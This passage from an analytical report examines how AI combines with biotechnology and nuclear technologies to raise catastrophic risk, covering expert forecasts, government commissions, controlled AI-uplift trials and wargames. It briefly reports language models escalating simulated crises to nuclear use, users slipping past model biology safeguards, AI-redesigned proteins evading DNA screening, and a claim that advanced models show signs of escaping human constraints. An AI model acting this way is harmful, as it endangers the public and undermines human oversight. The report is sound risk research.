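The risk with safeguards but without capable AI is an assumption. It should lie between 0 and 0.3%, because safeguards cannot push the risk below zero and should not raise it. The interaction is 1.25 − 0.4 − 0.3 plus this assumed risk, or between 0.55 and 0.85 percentage points. On these figures, capable AI and weak safeguards compound each other's risks.

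Subtracting medians is rough, and the 0.3 per cent already includes some chance that AI becomes this capable. The bigger problem is that the safeguards cover both AI and DNA. Protecting the AI models limits attackers' access to them, so some of the interaction is the difference between having AI and not having it. Asking about DNA screening alone would reveal more about the combination of AI with cheap synthesis.

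Conditional forecasts can also reflect correlation rather than causation. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, gives an example from American politics. Forecasters who don't think Democrats harm the economy might still expect a weaker economy in 2027 if the Democrats win in 2026, because an already bad economy could cause that win and then stay bad. Similarly, a world where AI passes a hard virology test early may also have cheaper laboratory robots and less regulation, and an expert who imagines that world may raise the forecast because of the robots. Alexander suggests that forecasters could get closer to cause and effect by specifying more of these background conditions.

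Most participants had expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030, but the Forecasting Research Institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity group, found that OpenAI's o3 model had already done so by April 2025. If the earlier forecasts were right about how this would affect the risk, experts should then have put that risk at around 1.5 per cent.

Parry, Williams and colleagues later asked 77 forecasters, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, for the chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028, and the median was again 0.3 per cent. This was a different group, and the definition of harm was slightly broader because it also counted outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage. The broader definition should raise the estimate, if anything. One explanation is that people treat a hypothetical test result as a sign of much wider abilities, and find it less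 impressive once it happens.

Parry and colleagues then told the forecasters that AI had helped novices less in a laboratory trial than most of the forecasters had predicted. Of the 65 who answered again, 26 lowered their estimate of the outbreak risk, 30 kept it and nine raised it. The median estimate fell to 0.2 per cent. Experts do not always overestimate AI. These forecasters did so for the laboratory trial, but the earlier group underestimated how well it would do on a written test.

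The forecasters said their median estimate of the outbreak risk would rise from the original 0.3 per cent to 0.7 per cent if future trials showed that AI raised novices' success from 5 to 25 per cent, and to 1.3 per cent if half of the novices succeeded. The estimated risk therefore rises less steeply than novices' success. Both answers would fit if about a third of the original risk grew in proportion to that success and the rest came from routes that AI help for novices hardly affects, such as accidents at professional laboratories, which the question also counted.

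Since September 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute has been putting similar questions to AI models. Its *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) introduces a dashboard that combines the forecasts of four leading models. Each model's estimate of the probability of an AI-related catastrophe by 2030 was about 1.4 times as high if AI was assumed to advance faster than the model had forecast. Models can answer thousands of questions, so covering all 66 pairs of military technologies would be manageable. However, Alexander reports that when the institute tested AI models on conditional questions about a year earlier, they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones.

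### American commissions and the motives of states

Official commissions have made stronger claims while explaining their methods less clearly. In its March 2021 final report, the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence warned that AI might help someone engineer a pathogen to be more lethal or to target people with a particular genetic profile. SIPRI's researchers had considered genetic targeting two years earlier and found no urgent or major risk. The mechanism the commission described is a reason to investigate, but it does not show how much AI would add to the risk.

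In its April 2025 report, the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, which Congress created in 2021, worried mainly that China would overtake the United States. It predicted a "ChatGPT moment" for biotechnology, in which AI would suddenly make biology much easier to engineer, and asked Congress to spend at least $15 billion over five years. The commission consulted widely among officials, companies and researchers, but the published evidence on misuse was thin. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024), a review released four months earlier, had called the existing studies "nascent, often speculative in nature".

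Congress adopted some of the commission's proposals in the defence act it passed in December 2025, including limits on federal business with certain Chinese biotechnology companies. These limits may protect American data and supply chains, but they do little to stop someone from combining a chatbot with mail-order DNA, so the policy is mostly a response to competition with China.

More recent American proposals deal with the combination of AI and biotechnology. *An Update to The Apollo Program for Biodefense* (Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, July 2026) made AI the sixteenth priority on its list of technologies and called for safeguards on AI models and for AI-assisted disease surveillance. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, August 2026), a Harvard study of "bioconvergence", made separate recommendations for general AI models, biological data, specialised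 biological AI tools and DNA synthesis. If an attacker needs all of these, blocking any one also reduces the danger from the others.

A 2025 article in *Frontiers in Political Science* argues that technology is not the main driver of state biological weapons programmes, whereas the assessments above all assume that a lack of capability holds attackers back. History gives the article's argument some support. The United States had one of the most advanced programmes in the world when President Nixon ended it in 1969. The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention and then secretly expanded its own programme, partly because many Soviet officials assumed that the Americans were cheating.

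AI may add a good deal to the risk that a government will build biological weapons if it wants them, but almost nothing if it doesn't. Motive and technology can therefore compound each other, much as political hostility and missile technology can. The argument applies less well to terrorists. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995, had the motive and plenty of money, but its earlier attempts to attack people with anthrax and botulinum toxin failed.

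### Chinese views

The IFSH survey included no experts based in China, which may have affected its most favourable result. Western experts expected AI for command and surveillance to calm a crisis because everyone would be better informed. A Chinese planner might object that this AI would also help the United States locate China's missiles.

*Living with Uncertainty* (2020), by the Chinese scholar Wu Riqiang, gives a reason to take this objection seriously. Wu models an American attack on China's nuclear forces and argues that China has relied on leaving an attacker unsure whether it could destroy every weapon. AI that reduced this uncertainty would weaken China's deterrent even if it made no missile faster or more accurate. Surveillance AI may therefore be stabilising or not depending on who has it and which side relies more on concealing its weapons.

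China's official position is similar. In a 2021 paper on military AI, the government urged states, especially major powers, not to seek absolute military advantage through AI and warned that it could deepen strategic miscalculation. This argument suits China, which has a smaller nuclear force than the United States, but an American government would probably argue the same if it had the smaller force.

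A newer Chinese concern is that people could lose control of AI. In November 2026, *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* The essay warns that the most advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. It suggests that Beijing may be more willing to discuss AI safety, but its warning is about AI alone and isn't evidence that AI makes missiles or pathogens more dangerous.

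### Human control of nuclear weapons

On 16 November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden of the United States and Xi Jinping of China affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The American AI commission had recommended such a pledge in 2021, and the Pentagon's 2022 nuclear review had committed the United States to keeping a person involved. France and Britain have made a broader pledge to maintain human control and involvement in "all actions critical to informing and executing" a nuclear decision.

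The UN General Assembly's resolution *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) is broader still. It demands human control and oversight of entire nuclear command, control and communications systems, and urges nuclear states to publish policies that guarantee it. The Assembly adopted it on 1 December by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. The United States, Russia, France, Britain, Israel and North Korea voted against it. Mennesson and Harjani (2026), in *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus*, note that no nuclear-armed state supported the resolution, so China, India and Pakistan abstained.

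Three of the governments that opposed the resolution had already promised not to let machines launch nuclear weapons, so the vote does not show that the opponents want this. It does show how unwilling they are to accept limits set by others. Arms Control Today's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* reports that Washington and Moscow also opposed a second, more general resolution on military AI. In April 2026, *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3*, from the Indian think tank ORF, judged that rivalry, uneven commitments and the divide between nuclear and non-nuclear states still limited what the resolution on nuclear weapons could achieve. General Assembly resolutions are not legally binding, and outsiders would struggle to check what software a government runs in its command bunkers.

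Even perfect compliance with the Biden–Xi statement would not prevent most of the dangerous combinations. AI could still help to find mobile launchers, attack warning satellites or speed up a conventional war. A president could keep full control of the decision to use nuclear weapons but make it in a few minutes, relying on a faulty warning system. The French and British wording addresses this last case by covering the information behind the decision, though it cannot stop people from trusting a machine too much. A government could let field commanders fire on their own authority without breaking the Biden–Xi pledge, because a human would still make the decision. The pledge also does not cover biological weapons.

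Favaro and colleagues suggest designing arms control with several technologies in mind. They cite as a precedent the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited missile defences and linked those limits to limits on offensive missiles. A modern agreement might ban attacks on early-warning satellites, which would remove one step from a surprise attack however good the AI and the missiles became. But the United States left the treaty in 2002, and experts in the IFSH survey expected great-power competition to keep driving the development of all these technologies.

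## What controlled experiments found

An experiment can measure how much AI adds to a danger, at least for one task, by giving AI to some people and not to others. Without such experiments, experts can only estimate the effect. Most of the experiments are about biology, because researchers can use harmless tasks that require skills similar to those needed for dangerous ones.

### Novices in the laboratory and at the computer

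Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran the largest trial in a real laboratory, with 153 participants who had little or no laboratory experience. The researchers randomly assigned 77 to use the leading AI models of mid-2025 as well as the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. Participants had eight weeks to work on five tasks. They received safety training but no lessons in technique. The main measure was how many people completed three core tasks, which stand in for the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence.

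Four people with AI (5.2 per cent) and five without it (6.6 per cent) completed all three. That difference could easily be due to chance. If AI had no effect, the AI group would still have made at least four of the nine completions about 76 per cent of the time (P = 0.759).

But so few people finished that the trial can't rule out a large effect either. One more completion in the AI group would have brought the two groups almost level. The researchers had planned for completion rates of about 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it. At the rates they saw, they had little more than a one in three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The results are compatible with AI cutting the completion rate by three-quarters, multiplying it by 2.6, or anything in between.

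AI does seem to have helped participants make progress. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked, a larger share of the AI group reached the step. In the cell-growing task, 69 per cent of the AI group succeeded, against 55 per cent of the others, and they did so about six days sooner. Pooling all five tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that AI multiplies the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6. They added this analysis because completion rates were so low, and it therefore deserves less weight than the result they had planned to report.

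Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found a much larger effect on problems that people can solve at a computer. They gave 57 novices eight sets of biology tasks, some of which took up to 13 hours. Accuracy was about 5 per cent for novices with only the internet and just over 17 per cent for those with AI, a little more than three times as high. The researchers' headline figure is that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate, but 4.16 is the ratio of the two groups' odds, meaning the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. Novices with AI also beat experts without it on three of the four sets with expert scores. On one of the eight sets AI made no clear difference, perhaps because the researchers had given the novices the key scientific paper.

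The usual explanation for the gap between the two studies is tacit knowledge. A chatbot can describe healthy cells, but the novice has to recognise them under a microscope and keep them free of contamination. Both groups in the laboratory trial rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, which makes sense if they mostly needed to see how the procedures are done. Model choice probably doesn't explain the gap, since both studies used OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5.

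Tacit knowledge can't be the full explanation, though. Growing cells takes considerable manual skill, yet more than half of the novices managed it without AI, and AI also helped most clearly with this task. They did far worse at assembling DNA, where the models often gave them wrong sequences and materials. That was a failure of information, which better models could correct. Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, describe a later analysis arguing that the tacit-knowledge barrier is overstated. They also warn against directly comparing estimates from such different studies.

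Participants may also have used the AI poorly. In the computer study, the models alone often scored higher than the novices using them. Luca Righetti, a co-author of the laboratory trial, points out in an essay for METR, which evaluates AI models, that 40 per cent of the AI group never uploaded an image, although AI can help to diagnose a failed experiment from a photograph. Four new frontier models came out during the trial, and AI has improved a great deal since. The trial is a good guide to what novices could do with AI in the summer of 2025, but not to what they could do now.

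Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, tested whether AI helps non-experts plan chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks, a task between answering questions and doing laboratory work. In the study, run largely by Amazon researchers, participants wrote plans with or without an AI model, and experts graded the plans without knowing who had used AI. The researchers confirmed a material benefit from AI only for radiological weapons. Good answers to biology questions may therefore not lead to a better plan for a biological attack.

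### Trained biologists and the developers' thresholds

Trained people might gain more from AI than novices, because they can ask better questions and catch more mistakes. In April 2026, Anthropic reported two trials of trained people in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the safety report it published with the model. In the first, biologists with PhDs had 16 hours to write a complete protocol for a difficult virology task. Graders checked for 18 mistakes, any of which would make the whole procedure fail.

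The 12 biologists who used Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 of these mistakes and wrote significantly better protocols than the six who had only the internet. Nobody wrote a complete protocol, and Anthropic notes that even a perfect one would be hard to carry out. The groups were also small. Biologists using an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 6.6 mistakes. Those using the still older Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6, though they could spread the work over four days instead of three. In the second trial, ten biologists used Mythos Preview to plan a biological catastrophe, and the graders judged that no plan was both greatly improved by the AI and likely to succeed.

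For its June 2026 card on Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic paired six biologists with specialists in using AI and asked each team to design a defence against an engineered crop disease. Three of the biologists were experts in plant disease and three were general microbiologists. Two of the three teams with a general microbiologist beat all the teams with a plant disease expert on scientific quality and feasibility. In September Anthropic repeated the exercise with five teams and a newer model, Mythos 5.1. The teams with plant disease experts did slightly better, but the graders couldn't reliably tell the two kinds of team apart.

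If AI lets generalists match specialists, AI and expertise partly substitute for each other. But neither exercise included teams without AI, so nobody knows how far apart the generalists and specialists would have been. The graders in June estimated that the work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI, but they did not test this.

Anthropic uses such results to judge its models against two thresholds. A model reaches the lower one if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make and use known chemical or biological weapons capable of catastrophic damage. The higher threshold concerns new weapons that could do far more harm than COVID-19 did. In April, Anthropic found it hard to be confident about the lower threshold and applied strong safeguards anyway. In September, it treated Mythos 5.1 as having reached the lower threshold but, with some uncertainty, not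 the higher one.

A model can reach the lower threshold without anyone having shown a novice building a weapon. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note in the *International AI Safety Report* that several companies added safeguards in 2025 because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices. That is a sensible reason for caution, but much weaker than evidence of harm.

Anthropic has also revised the higher threshold, according to its *Risk Report* (2026). In April, before the revision, it acknowledged that, read very literally, its definition already covered many models, since they make expert teams more productive. It judged Mythos Preview by a stricter standard, roughly whether the model was as useful as constant access to a world-leading expert, and said it would probably change the wording. In *Claude Opus 4.8*, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz objects that the new wording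 is strictly harder to meet because it counts only AI that replaces scarce human expertise and ignores other kinds of help.

MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* urges Anthropic to develop new tests with outsiders, run larger human trials and commission independent assessments. In November, Anthropic judged that its newest model, Mythos 5.2, was still below the higher threshold. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees but doubts that tests like these would give advance warning of a sudden jump.

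Most of these trials also used versions of the models without the safeguards usually applied to public releases. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the two share an underlying model, but the generally available Fable has strong biology safeguards, and organisations must apply to use Mythos. How much protection such safeguards give is uncertain. About 90 per cent of the AI users in the study by Zhang and colleagues gave no sign of difficulty getting past the safeguards on 2025 models.

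### Which studies test a combination?

None of these trials varied a second technology. They measured the effect of AI with current biology and laboratory equipment, so they cannot show whether that effect would be smaller with older equipment or larger with robots. To test whether AI and laboratory automation compound each other, researchers would need to randomly assign participants to four groups: one with neither tool, one with AI, one with an automated laboratory and one with both. The first laboratory trial included only the two groups without automation.

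| | People do the bench work | Robots do the bench work |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 6.6% completed the core tasks | Unknown |
| Internet and AI | 5.2% completed the core tasks | Unknown |

Laboratory automation could make the results in the right-hand column very different. A robot doesn't need to learn how to handle a pipette, so an AI that knows the theory but can't teach a novice the manual skills might become much more useful. Automation would not help someone who had ordered the wrong DNA, however. Hong and colleagues say their results may not apply to AI combined with tools that automate laboratory work.

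A four-group trial would have to be large. If comparing AI with no AI takes 150 people for a given precision, measuring the interaction equally precisely takes about 600, because the calculation combines the random errors of four groups, each with only a quarter of the participants. Detecting an interaction half the size of the AI effect with the same confidence would take about 2,400 people. The trial of 153 novices cost $1.9 million, according to METR, though most of the costs were fixed. Researchers could save money by measuring intermediate steps, since they can learn little about what helped along the way from final results if almost everyone fails.

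Engineers have shown that AI can run laboratory equipment. Chan and colleagues describe three validation experiments in which a robot followed instructions written by an OpenAI model and correctly assembled DNA. Another system, BioMARS, combined AI agents with a two-armed robot and grew cells about as well as people do by hand. In February 2026 OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks reported that GPT-5, designing experiments for Ginkgo's automated laboratory, had cut the cost of producing a protein by 40 per cent compared with the previous best method.

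These experiments make the concern SIPRI described about cloud laboratories more concrete. They measure how well AI and laboratory robots work together, but not how much of the success depends on combining them. Robots guided by conventional optimisation software were improving experiments before chatbots existed, and skilled people can run a robot without AI. A fair test of the interaction would compare the combination with both alternatives. It would also include novices, since the engineers who built these systems could presumably have done the experiments themselves.

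AI can also weaken a safeguard on another technology. In October 2025, a team led by Microsoft researchers reported in *Science* that software for screening DNA orders missed some AI-redesigned versions of harmful proteins but caught most of them after updates.

### Wargames with people

*Hacking Nuclear Stability* (2023), by Jacquelyn Schneider, Benjamin Schechter and Rachael Shaffer, used a nuclear wargame as an experiment. In small teams, 580 players acted as the leaders of a country in an imaginary crisis. Some teams had a cyber weapon that could attack the enemy's nuclear command and control, some learned that their own command system was vulnerable to such an attack, and others had both the weapon and the vulnerability, or neither.

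This experiment used the four-group design that the biology trials lack. Schneider and colleagues found that teams that feared losing control of their weapons had no immediate incentive to strike first, contrary to the "use it or lose it" argument. Confidence was the greater danger, because teams with a cyber weapon tended to trust it and to plan more aggressive attacks on the enemy's nuclear forces. Vulnerable teams were more inclined to let subordinates launch without asking, or to automate the decision, which makes an accidental launch more likely.

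The result supports Kroenig's view that frightened leaders have options other than a nuclear first strike, but some of the options players chose were also dangerous. It suggests that AI which seemed to reveal an enemy's missile launchers might be more dangerous because it made the attacker confident than because it frightened the defender, though nobody in the game had such AI. Both factors the researchers varied involved cyberattack, and their main conclusions describe the effect of each one, not any extra effect of having both. They call the design quasi-experimental, so differences between the teams may have had other causes. Players also don't face the real consequences of their decisions.

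### Wargames with language models

Language models can play war games thousands of times at little cost. Juan-Pablo Rivera, Gabriel Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had five models each play all eight countries in a simulated world. All five escalated conflicts in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London set three newer models against each other in 21 simulated nuclear crises. At least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon, meaning one intended for the battlefield, in about 95 per cent of the games.

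These results are a good reason not to let a language model command nuclear forces, and a warning to officials who might ask one for advice, but they are weak evidence about how human leaders would act. Max Lamparth and colleagues (2024) gave the same fictional crisis between the United States and China to 214 national security experts and to language models. The models and the experts played in broadly similar ways, but the models differed on many individual actions and could be more aggressive. Telling a model that its players were pacifists or aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference to how it played, so a simulation like this is unlikely to show how two presidents would act differently.

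Simulations could still help researchers choose which combinations to test with human players. Researchers could use a model to simulate a crisis many times with AI surveillance, with hypersonic missiles, with both and with neither. If the pair had an unusually large effect across several models, they could then run the same four versions with people.

The more likely near-term case is a human leader with an AI adviser. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn studied a simple version of this in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), asking 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft, sometimes with advice from a human or an AI. People with the least experience of AI tended to distrust it slightly, while those who knew a little tended to trust it too much. Greater knowledge reduced the overtrust. The participants were members of the public doing a quick task with nothing at stake, so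 the results are better evidence of how trust changes with experience than of how a general would behave.

Researchers could combine this kind of experiment with a wargame to test whether AI and short warning times compound each other. Officers would have either five or twenty minutes to judge possible missile attacks, with or without an AI adviser that was sometimes wrong. It would be evidence of compounding if the adviser's mistakes caused many more false alarms among officers with five minutes than among those with twenty.
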